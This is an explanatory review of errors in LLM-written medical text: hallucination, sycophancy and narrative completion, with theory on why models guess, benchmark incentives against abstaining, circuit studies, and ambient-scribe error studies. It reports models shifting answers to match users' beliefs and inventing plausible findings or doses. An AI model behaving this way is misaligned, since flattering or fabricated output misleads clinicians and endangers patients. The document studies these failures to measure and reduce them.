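# Hallucination, sycophancy and narrative completion in AI-generated medical text

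## Medical text generation and the three kinds of error

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft clinical notes, hospital summaries and imaging reports, and answer medical questions from doctors and patients. Their text reads fluently whether or not it is right, and it can go wrong in three ways. In *hallucination*, the model states something false or something its source does not support. In *sycophancy*, it shifts its answer towards what the user believes at the expense of accuracy. In *narrative completion*, it fills gaps in the patient's information with details typical of similar patients' stories and states them as fact.

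### How a language model writes

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness among the likelier candidates, appends it, and runs the computation again on the lengthened text until the reply ends. The probability of a whole text of $n$ tokens is therefore a product of single predictions:

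$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The part after the bar covers all the text so far: the request, any record that came with it, and the reply up to that point. Roustan and Bastardot (2025) explain the procedure to doctors in *The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models*, but wrongly state that the model considers only the previous token. The error matters because a page of unremarkable history followed by "Chest examination:" makes "clear" a very likely continuation, regardless of what happened during the visit.

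The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. At this stage the model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Instruction training then uses requests paired with good replies, which makes an answer the likely continuation. In preference training, people compare alternative replies, or a second model imitates their judgments, and developers adjust the LLM towards the replies that score higher. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters can reward agreeable answers as well as accurate ones, which is one way models become sycophantic.

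The prediction step does not check a sentence against the facts. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, held a workshop on this problem in February 2025. Its report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, concludes that plausible output is not guaranteed to be accurate and that the same request can produce different replies. In the United States, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats false output as a natural result of a design that approximates the statistics of its training data.

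### Medical uses and their sources

Checking a medical text means knowing its source: the transcript, record or image that the text should report.

An *ambient scribe* records a consultation and drafts the note from it. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes software that turns speech directly into notes and letters, so the source is the recording or its transcript. The draft is often a SOAP note, with sections for the patient's account (Subjective), the findings (Objective), the diagnosis (Assessment) and the treatment (Plan). The recording includes the patient's account because it is spoken, but it may miss findings, since a doctor can look at a throat or listen to a chest without speaking.

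A discharge summary condenses a hospital stay for the doctors who take over, and its source is the record of that stay: ward notes, test results, prescriptions. An imaging report has the image as its source, along with earlier scans and the referral. (Models sometimes describe an image they never received, an error that researchers call a mirage.)

Answers to questions are harder to check because their sources vary. Some systems retrieve documents before answering. SmartGuideline, the case study at the MHRA workshop, answers clinicians' questions from National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) guidelines and cites them. A general chatbot may have no source except the patient's own message, in which case a checker can only compare the answer with established medical knowledge.

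### Hallucination: compare the text with its source or with fact

A statement in generated text is a hallucination if the source does not support it or, where no source exists, if it does not match established fact.

*Faithfulness* is agreement with the source, as distinct from truth about the world. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses this distinction to separate faithfulness hallucinations from factuality hallucinations. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine contradicts the article, which researchers call an intrinsic error. A summary that adds a claim about China testing a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic error, because the article neither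 supports nor refutes the claim, which may be true.

*Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article for infectious disease doctors, gives an example of plain factual falsehood. GPT-3.5 wrote a treatment plan for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain, and recommended starting HIV drugs immediately. A randomised trial had already shown that doing so raises mortality compared with waiting.

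Text can be faithful to its source without being factually accurate, and the reverse is also possible. If a patient says she takes her blood pressure tablets for cholesterol, a faithful record of her account contains her mistake. Participants in the MHRA workshop discussed the opposite case, where output is accurate but draws on the model's general knowledge, outside the system's intended scope. They thought this output was especially difficult to identify, which makes sense because a reviewer with medical knowledge would see nothing wrong.

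*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that the distinction between faithfulness and factuality confuses the cause of an error (misreading the input, or not knowing something) with the standard used to detect it. This is a fair objection to using the labels to explain causes. Clinicians checking a note rarely know what caused an error, but they don't need to know this to compare the note against either standard.

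Medical definitions of hallucination vary much more than this. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) counts any claim that lacks support in the input or in medical knowledge. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* cites a definition that includes potential harm to decisions and patients. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* has seven categories, including unsafe recommendations and failure to follow instructions. A study of medical summaries reported by Clinical Trials Arena also counted statements that were too general compared with the source notes as hallucinations. It seems better to grade harm separately. The MHRA's case study does this with the framework from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which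 classes a hallucination as major if it could have affected a clinical decision and minor otherwise. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool their results, partly because their definitions differed.

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, measured how much the hallucination rate depends on the definition of hallucination. An LLM judge, a model that grades another model's text, checked LLM-written SOAP notes from 100 consultations under two sets of instructions. The first set told the judge to flag everything the transcript did not state outright, and the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. The second set allowed paraphrase, equivalent drug names and any inference a trained clinician would draw, and gave the judge reference material on medical terms.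 The rate fell to 9.1%, compared with 10.4% for human annotators.

The strict reading clearly counts some legitimate inferences as errors. A patient with burning stomach pain who takes antacids may well have an ulcer, and a note should be able to call that likely. But the team works for Augnito, a scribe vendor with an interest in the lower figure, and matching averages do not show that the judge and the humans flagged the same sentences. The team's scheme also lists baseless speculation and contradiction separately without clearly distinguishing them. Its example of baseless speculation is a note that gives a family history of diabetes to a patient who reported no family history, which looks like a contradiction.

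### Sycophancy: change only the user's belief

Testing for sycophancy requires running the model twice with the same facts and question, changing only the user's stated belief. The model is sycophantic on that question if its answer shifts away from the accurate one to match the user's belief. A shift alone does not show sycophancy, because a doctor's opinion is sometimes evidence. If a doctor who has just listened to the patient's chest says "I think it's pneumonia", it may be sensible for the model's answer to move towards pneumonia.

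In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues test ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in medical conversations in which the user's pushback escalates. At each turn, they score how far the model fails to conform to the user's position, a measure they call Resistance. The request itself can also rest on a mistaken belief, which a patient may not recognize. *When helpfulness backfires* examines illogical requests for medical information, where any compliant answer must be false, and attributes models' compliance to helpfulness taking priority over honesty.

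### Narrative completion: remove something the text needs

In this test, the tester removes a piece of necessary information and checks whether the output reports the gap or fills it. The right response is *abstention*, which means saying that the answer is unknown or the information is missing. For this reason, participants in the MHRA workshop wanted "insufficient information" to be an available reply.

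*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) comes close to such a test. Models rewrote patients' own accounts of illness in the compact style of a clinical case description, which normally opens with the patient's age. In one group of rewrites, 34% supplied a numeric age. Only 12% of these invented ages matched the original case in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, so recall of the original case explains few of them. Each clinically relevant addition lowered the probability of a correct answer by one percentage point.

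A fair test needs a control in which the information is present, because a system can also report gaps that do not exist. On 35 of 333 test questions, SmartGuideline replied that it could not answer, although its documents contained the necessary information. This is an *omission*, in which a relevant fact in the source is left out of the text. A tester who only removed information would have mistaken these replies for good behaviour.

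### One consultation, three tests

The following case is invented. A 58-year-old woman has had a dry cough for six weeks, without fever or phlegm, and otherwise feels well. She mentions that she started ramipril, a blood pressure drug, two months ago. The doctor reads out a normal temperature, does not listen to her chest, tells her that she has a chest infection and prescribes amoxicillin. Ramipril is well known for causing a dry cough, and the timing fits. The scribe drafts this:

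> Dry cough for six weeks, no fever or sputum. Takes ramipril 5 mg daily. Temperature normal. Lungs clear. History typical of a chest infection. Plan: amoxicillin.

Comparing the draft with the transcript shows that nobody mentioned a dose, so the "5 mg" is a hallucination, even if the pharmacy's records turn out to show 5 mg. The draft would have recorded the diagnosis faithfully if it had read "Doctor's impression: chest infection", since a scribe should record the doctor's conclusion even when it is wrong. Instead, "History typical of a chest infection" presents the history as support for that conclusion.

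One can test whether the endorsement is sycophantic by removing the doctor's diagnosis and the prescription that reveals it, then asking the model for an assessment. If the new draft identifies ramipril as the cause, the doctor's belief influenced the original answer. If it still identifies an infection, the model has made a medical error rather than a sycophantic one.

Two versions of the transcript can test the "lungs clear" entry. In the first, the doctor listens and reports crackles at the base of the left lung, and the note should record them. The second omits that exchange, and the note should say that no chest findings were available, since it is impossible to tell from the transcript whether the doctor did not listen or listened in silence. "Lungs clear" fills the gap with the usual phrase, and a colleague who sees the patient next week will read it as an examination result. The ramipril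 dose was probably filled in the same way, since 5 mg is a common dose.

The more lenient judge instructions of Vachhani and colleagues allow standard summary phrases that suit the overall picture, such as "in no acute distress" for a patient with normal vital signs, but rule out any test or procedure that the transcript does not mention. They do not clearly settle whether "lungs clear" is acceptable, because it is both a stock phrase and an examination result.

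### Overlaps and disputed names

Narrative completion usually produces a hallucination, because the source does not support the filler. An exception is when a mother asks how much paracetamol her child may take without giving the child's weight, and the reply gives the dose for an average five-year-old without mentioning the assumption, since every sentence in that reply may be medically sound.

Sycophancy may leave no false sentence in the text. If the draft above had recorded the doctor's diagnosis neutrally and omitted ramipril's side effect, comparing it with the transcript would have revealed no error. Only the run without the doctor's diagnosis could show that the model omits a correction once the doctor has expressed a view.

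Researchers disagree about how to classify sycophancy. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, make it a subtype of hallucination, under failures to handle instructions. Cossio lists pandering to users among the causes of hallucination. *Ensuring Safety and Trust* treats hallucination and sycophancy as separate parts of truthfulness. The choice affects what a score means. In the benchmark of Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a hallucination rate of 42.6% on instructions overall, but 11.5% on sycophancy and 88% on failure to refuse, so the overall rate is a poor measure of its sycophancy.

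Some clinicians would drop the word "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and LLMs have no sensory experiences. For this reason, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation", which means producing incorrect narrative details, shaped by prior knowledge, expectation and context, without recognising that they are incorrect. NIST also uses "confabulation", both for false content and for output that diverges from the input. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word much more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a rerun may change them. Its example is a model that names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others.

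The psychiatric sense of "confabulation" fits narrative completion rather well. The narrow technical sense covers only arbitrary errors, so it can exclude narrative completion, as when an AI scribe wrongly writes "lungs clear" on every run. "Hallucination" is still the more common word, and its meaning in medicine is at least as settled.

In language research, "narrative completion" names a harmless exercise. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, place it in a line of work on story understanding in which models choose or write the missing part of a story. For their benchmark, they cut one to three sentences from stories, news reports and encyclopedia articles, 9,142 items in all, and scored 20 models on how well they filled the gap. The models' whole task was to fill it plausibly. As the name of an error in medical text, the term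 is only a working definition, based on the removal test. Much of the same behaviour appears in the literature as confabulation or as extrinsic hallucination, which Cossio links to models bridging gaps in their knowledge.

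## How models come to state false facts

A language model can state a falsehood because it fails to recall a fact from its training or because it incorrectly copies a fact from the source it was given. The best-developed theory concerns recall, but much of a clinical note depends on copying, for which there is less evidence.

### Errors from error-free training data

Models repeat some of the mistakes in their training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining would produce a model that generates falsehoods even if the training text contained no errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restates the proof and adds experiments.

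The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements, drawn from the training distribution, and half are plausible false ones, drawn at random. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement: label a statement valid if its probability exceeds $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements, and invalid otherwise. The model's rate of false output then has a floor:

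$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is the share of test items it labels wrongly. $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, which include "I don't know". The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the training distribution.

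The factor of two arises because false statements make up only half of the test. Each false statement is therefore only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but one that the model labels valid has a probability of more than $1/|E|$ of appearing in its output. A true statement labelled invalid leads to false output less directly. The model has given it too little probability, and if the model is well calibrated, the missing probability must be assigned to other statements below the cut-off. True statements there can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of it, so the rest goes to false statements.

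A birthday that never appears in the training data illustrates the inequality. There is one true date and 364 false ones. With no information about which is correct, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid. Only the true date is mislabelled, but it makes up half the test, so the labelling error is 1/2. With $\delta$ at zero, the floor is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364}$, or about 99.7%. The model names a wrong date 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

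The inequality holds for any model, but it is informative only if $|V|/|E|$ and $\delta$ are both small. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If the model gave the statements above the cut-off too much total probability, scaling that probability down would improve its predictions of the training text, which is what pretraining rewards. A model that answers everything with "I don't know" never errs. The inequality allows this because the model's $\delta$ is very large, but such a model is useless for predicting text.

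### Facts that appear only once

The floor on errors matters most for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model cannot work out from patterns as it can spelling. Kalai and colleagues estimate this floor from the singleton rate, the share of statements of such facts in the training data that give a fact stated only once. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements are about people whose birthday is stated only once, the rate is 20%, and a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

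Facts the model has seen only once are used to estimate how many facts it has never seen, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. This does not imply that models forget what they have seen only once. If a fifth of the sightings in a bird survey are of species seen only once, then roughly a fifth of further sightings will probably be of new species. A model asked about a person it has never seen can only guess the date.

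The full bound is less tidy than "at least 20%". With a singleton rate of $sr$ and $N$ training statements, it holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

For birthdays, $|E|$ is 364. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is at least about 8% for a million statements and about 18% for 100 million. The singleton rate is therefore a good estimate of the minimum error rate only when the sample is large. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so the minimum can't be much higher than that.

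The bound applies to some medical facts more than others. The usual dose of a common drug appears in many documents, as a country's capital does, so the bound does not predict errors about it. A drug interaction described in a single case report is more like a birthday in an obituary. But medical facts follow more patterns than birthdays do. A model, like a person, can often predict a drug's side effects from its class, so it should do better than the bound for arbitrary facts suggests. These patterns can also lead to errors. When GPT-3.5 advised starting HIV drugs immediately in a patient with cryptococcal meningitis, it may have applied the general rule of early HIV treatment, to which this infection is an exception.

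The singleton explanation fits references poorly. Authors, journals and universities repeat the details of a publication in many places, so the singleton rate should be low, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This is plausible, but it means that a low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy.

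### Why guessing survives later training

Instruction and preference training can reduce false output, and a model that has learned to say "I don't know" does not have to guess a person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues attribute continued guessing to the way developers grade their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". On 100 questions where a guess has a 10% chance of being right, a model that always guesses earns about 10 points and gives about 90 false answers, while a model that always abstains gives no false answers but scores 0 and ranks lower.

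Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Medical exam sets such as MedQA also reward guessing if the grader counts only correct answers.

A model can be more accurate than another and still give far more false answers. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

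A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model that is right with probability $q$ can expect to score

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering, which is above zero exactly when $q$ exceeds $t$. For $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) At 80% confidence, answering earns $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ on average and is worth it. At 70% it earns $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so the model should abstain. The guess with a 10% chance now loses 2.6 points.

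Kalai and colleagues tested how this affects a developer's choices. They added a simple check to four leading models of late 2025: the model answers a question twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention a scoring rule. The wrong-answer rates were calculated from the published scores by subtraction.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with check |
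|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removes about two thirds of the wrong answers and costs seven points of accuracy. A developer who wants to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. When Kalai and colleagues wrote the scoring rule into each question, the check improved the score of every model at every penalty they tried, including no penalty at all. (With no penalty, the check picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

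This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage caution, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from that pressure. Kalai and colleagues changed the questions and the scoring, and did not compare models trained under different grading schemes. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

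### Copying from a source

The training data contained nothing about the woman with the cough in the consultation above, so the singleton rate does not apply to her ramipril dose. The model only has to copy the dose if the transcript states it. If the transcript omits it, the model is in much the same position as with an unknown birthday, except that doses follow patterns, so a guess of 5 mg will often be right.

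Kalai and colleagues extend their general inequality to models that respond to a prompt, and a transcript is part of a prompt. The extended inequality implies that a model unable to tell supported sentences from unsupported ones will write unsupported ones. That seems right, but it doesn't show how often a model fails to tell them apart when the transcript contains the answer. Their framework also leaves out errors that depend on facts outside the prompt and the reply. For example, if the doctor listened to the woman's chest without speaking, neither the transcript nor the note can establish whether "lungs clear" is true.

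Copying can fail because the probability of each token depends on both the source and patterns from training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poor recording garbles a dose. The garbled sound is ten times likelier if the patient said 1.25 mg than if she said 5 mg, but 5 mg is twenty times as common in the training text. A well-calibrated predictor combines these ratios and rates 5 mg twice as likely. If she actually said 1.25 mg, the model gets her dose wrong, even though 5 mg was the best guess across all patients. With a clear transcript, the evidence for 1.25 mg would be overwhelming, and the model should copy the dose correctly. If models do weigh sources in this way, their copying errors will mostly affect patients with unusual details, which are often the details the next doctor most needs.

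Trigram models, which dominated language modelling in the 1980s and 1990s, clearly show how a learned pattern can override the source text. They predict each word from only the two before it. Kalai and colleagues consider the openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", which should end with "her mind" and "his mind". The first word of each opening determines the right ending, but the model uses only "out of", so it must get at least half the endings wrong if the two openings are equally common.

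Current LLMs can take in a whole consultation at once, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) argues that they use far less of a long text than they can nominally accept, partly because training gives them little practice with distant positions. It also argues that in models that take images, language dominates the training and the visual part adapts too little. When writing an imaging report, such a model could rely on what reports usually contain. Both limitations would in principle make copying errors more likely, but neither argument includes an error rate for clinical text.

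Copying can also fail on a very short source. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. This is probably because the model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which hide its spelling. A learned expectation need not have played any part. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D.

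Studies of models' internal workings also support treating recall and copying separately. These studies examine attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the current prediction. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found some heads dedicated to copying from the text so far, and work that found distinct heads for using supplied text and for using stored knowledge. A model with both kinds can, in principle, rely too much on one and too little on the other.

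This evidence makes it likely that learned expectations sometimes override a source, but it does not show how often this happens in medical text. The rewritten patient accounts described earlier come closest to clinical practice, but in those the models added missing ages rather than contradicting a stated fact. A direct test would change one clear detail in a transcript from a common value to a rare one and compare how often each value appears in the resulting note.

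### The choice between answering and abstaining

Nguyen and colleagues looked inside models for the point at which a reply becomes either an answer or an admission of ignorance. They tested ten open models from five families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi), each with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They took 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. KUQ contains questions that nobody can answer, such as those about future events. SQuAD 2.0 pairs a passage with questions, some of which the passage does not answer. MuSiQue questions require several documents, and the unanswerable versions lack one of them. SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue resemble the removal test for narrative completion, although neither is medical.

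The measurement uses only the first token of the reply. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Insufficient", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. They then subtracted the score of the most likely abstaining token from that of the most likely answering token. If this margin is positive, the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

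The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so it carried some information about which questions the models could not answer. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

To find out which parts of a model produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues attached a dial to every attention head and to every feed-forward block, which processes what the heads bring in. They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on the others. In one run the training also pushed every dial up, and in a separate run it pushed every dial down. Most dials moved in the direction they were pushed. The parts whose dials did not, a median of 5.2% of the total, make up what they call the commit-abstain circuit. Parts that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers, and parts that favour abstaining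 in later ones. Even when a model correctly abstained, the running total favoured answering through the first 80% of its layers.

The interventions show that these parts affect whether the model answers or abstains. Amplifying the abstention parts up to threefold cut the rate of answering unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of abstaining on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the answering parts had the opposite effects. A tenfold boost to the answering parts almost eliminated needless abstentions, but the model still gave many unsupported answers even after a thousandfold boost to the abstention parts.

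Removing the answering parts also made the models answer more. 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% flipped the other way. This result doesn't fit a simple account in which these parts push towards answering and the others push more weakly towards abstaining. The models also became worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, so the answering parts seem to carry much of the information needed for this decision. A part's label depends on how its contribution differs between the two kinds of question, so a part can count as abstention-promoting even if it pushes towards answering on both.

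The most secure finding seems to be that models contain more information about whether a question can be answered than their replies use. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the circuit's activity and decide whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the model's own margin. The same kind of classifier did only about as well as the margin when it read randomly chosen parts of the model outside the circuit, so the gain came from the circuit and not merely from adding a classifier.

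The pattern recurred across five families of small models, and the classifier also helped in two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues also cite evaluations in which leading models fail to abstain reliably. The behaviour is therefore common to small and large models, but the evidence doesn't show that the same internal arrangement causes it in clinical systems many times the size, whose internals outsiders usually cannot inspect.

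The form of the output may be a bigger obstacle than size. These experiments concern single questions, where the first token usually determines whether the model answers or abstains. A clinical note opens the same way whatever is missing, and the model has to choose whether to abstain partway through, after "Chest examination:" and again after each drug name. A method that examines only the start of a reply can't detect what happens at those points. Nguyen and colleagues also did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, which would include errors in copying a stated dose.

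### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Mohsin and colleagues argue that no LLM can ever be free of hallucination. In their main proof, they list every possible model and every possible input, then define the "true" answer to input 1 as something other than model 1's output, the "true" answer to input 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. They add that no program can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop, so any model given this task must fail on infinitely many cases. A model of finite size also cannot store an unlimited number of unrelated facts.

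The main proof is mathematically sound, but it defines "truth" solely so that every model on the list gets something wrong. It doesn't show that any of these failures involve medical questions, or that failures are common. A further theorem is that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, but its printed proof contains a small error. It assigns input $k$ to model number $k \bmod (k+1)$, which is always $k$, so it again guarantees only one failure per model. Assigning infinitely many inputs to each model would repair the proof.

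A more basic objection is that these proofs give no credit for abstaining. In the main proof, any output that differs from the supposed truth counts as a hallucination, including "I don't know". In the proof about computer programs, the model may answer only yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could refuse such questions, but they count the refusal as incompleteness. That is a real failing, but a clinician would much prefer a refusal to an invented answer.

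Kalai and colleagues accept that errors are unavoidable only for a calibrated model straight out of pretraining. Their counterexample is a program with a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Three of the four people who wrote the 2025 paper worked at OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the problem being fixable, but the counterexample still holds.

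The claim holds easily, though, because the program can do almost nothing. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work which found that, for broad classes of languages, models that generalise beyond their training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The amplification experiment shows a similar trade-off in practice, with fewer unsupported answers but more needless abstentions.

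An ambient scribe has an easier task than a model that must answer any question. It works from a finite transcript, and a careful reader can decide whether the transcript supports most sentences in a note. None of the impossibility proofs shows that a model can't do the same.

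## False statements in notes, summaries and references

Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to check clinical notes written by GPT-4 against consultation transcripts, sentence by sentence. They ran 18 experiments, most of which changed the prompt or the steps that led to the note. Each experiment produced 25 notes, mostly from mock primary care consultations, for a total of 450 notes and 12,999 sentences. Two doctors reviewed each note, marking hallucinated sentences in the note and omitted sentences in the transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

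The doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences, or 1.47% of the total. Of these, 84 (44%) were major errors, which could have affected a clinical decision. The doctors also found 1,712 omissions among the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these (16.7%) were major.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true of a single error, but omissions were about nine times as common, so major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84. The reported rates of the two errors are much closer because omissions were counted as a percentage of sentences in the transcripts and hallucinations as a percentage of sentences in the notes, and the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences.

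### Kinds of error and where they occur

Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications, which have no basis in the transcript. The "5 mg" in the ramipril example would be a fabrication. Another 56 were negations, which deny something clinically relevant, for example when a doctor orders a blood test and the note records that no tests are needed. In 33 cases the model mixed up unrelated topics, and in 20 it proposed a cause that nobody had mentioned.

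Asgari and colleagues found the most major hallucinations in the Plan section (21%), followed by the Assessment (10.5%) and Symptoms (5.2%) sections. These percentages appear to be shares of all 191 hallucinations, since only that total gives whole numbers of sentences (40, 20 and 10). If so, nearly half of the 84 major hallucinations were in the Plan. Most negations were also in the Plan. One possible reason is that doctors often weigh options aloud before settling on one, so a transcript can contain several plans when only the last one counts. Errors in the Plan are particularly dangerous because colleagues and patients act on it.

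The 1.47% figure is an average across the company's original prompts, improved versions and designs that failed. One failed design produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The average also seems to include 25 notes that clinicians wrote for comparison. The model, GPT-4-32k-0613, dates from 2023, so the figure is a poor guide to current products.

### How the prompt changed the error rate

The results of three of the experiments, each with 25 notes, show how much the set-up matters:

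| Set-up | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt (Experiment 3) | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Revised structured prompt (Experiment 8) | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Facts extracted first (Experiment 5) | 25 | 47 | 188 |

In the prompt for Experiment 3, Asgari and colleagues warned the model that every decision was "life or death" and told it to write "not mentioned" for information missing from the transcript. For Experiment 8, they dropped the warning and specified the contents of a SOAP note in much more detail. They asked for all important negative findings, such as the absence of fever, and allowed the model to give a problem's status as "unknown".

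The fall in major hallucinations from four to one may be luck. If the two prompts were equally good and errors occurred independently, five errors would split at least this unevenly three times in eight. The fall in major omissions is harder to attribute to chance. But so many instructions changed between the prompts that it is impossible to tell which ones helped.

In Experiment 5, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. Total hallucinations rose from 9 to 54, probably because the second step used the list instead of the conversation as its source, so it could not correct any facts that the first step had garbled or taken out of context.

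In another series of experiments, the model filled in a fixed form suitable for an electronic record. Between the first and fourth versions of the instructions, major omissions fell from 61 to none, minor omissions from 130 to 54, and hallucinations from four to three. Better instructions therefore reduced omissions more than hallucinations, although there were few hallucinations to remove.

These results probably overstate how well the best prompts work. Asgari and colleagues revised the prompts after seeing errors and then tested the new versions on the same consultations, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new patients. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which used the baseline prompts in its product.

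They also claim error rates below those of human clinicians, based on earlier work by Moramarco and colleagues in which clinicians' notes averaged one error and four omissions. The best form-filling version had about 2.2 omissions per note. But when Tortus AI's own clinicians wrote notes from the transcripts, their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. The study's evidence that the model beats clinicians is therefore mixed.

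### Errors from speech recognition

An ambient scribe can also record something false before the language model starts writing. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (Verma, Bains and colleagues, 2026) describes how speech recognition first turns the sound into a transcript, which an LLM then turns into a note.

If a patient says "I haven't had chest pain" and the software transcribes it as "I have had chest pain", a note faithful to the transcript will report chest pain. The software might also confuse hydralazine, a blood pressure drug, with hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. If it attributes a daughter's remark about her own diabetes to her mother, the mother's note will wrongly record diabetes. Checking these notes against the transcript will not reveal the errors, because the transcript contains them too, so a reviewer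 needs the recording or someone who was in the room.

The LLM may use context to correct some of these mistakes, such as "hydroxyzine" recorded as a patient's drug for high blood pressure. But relying on context can also lead it to replace a correct, unusual word with a common one, as with the garbled ramipril dose. The two stages therefore need testing together, by comparing the final note with the recording.

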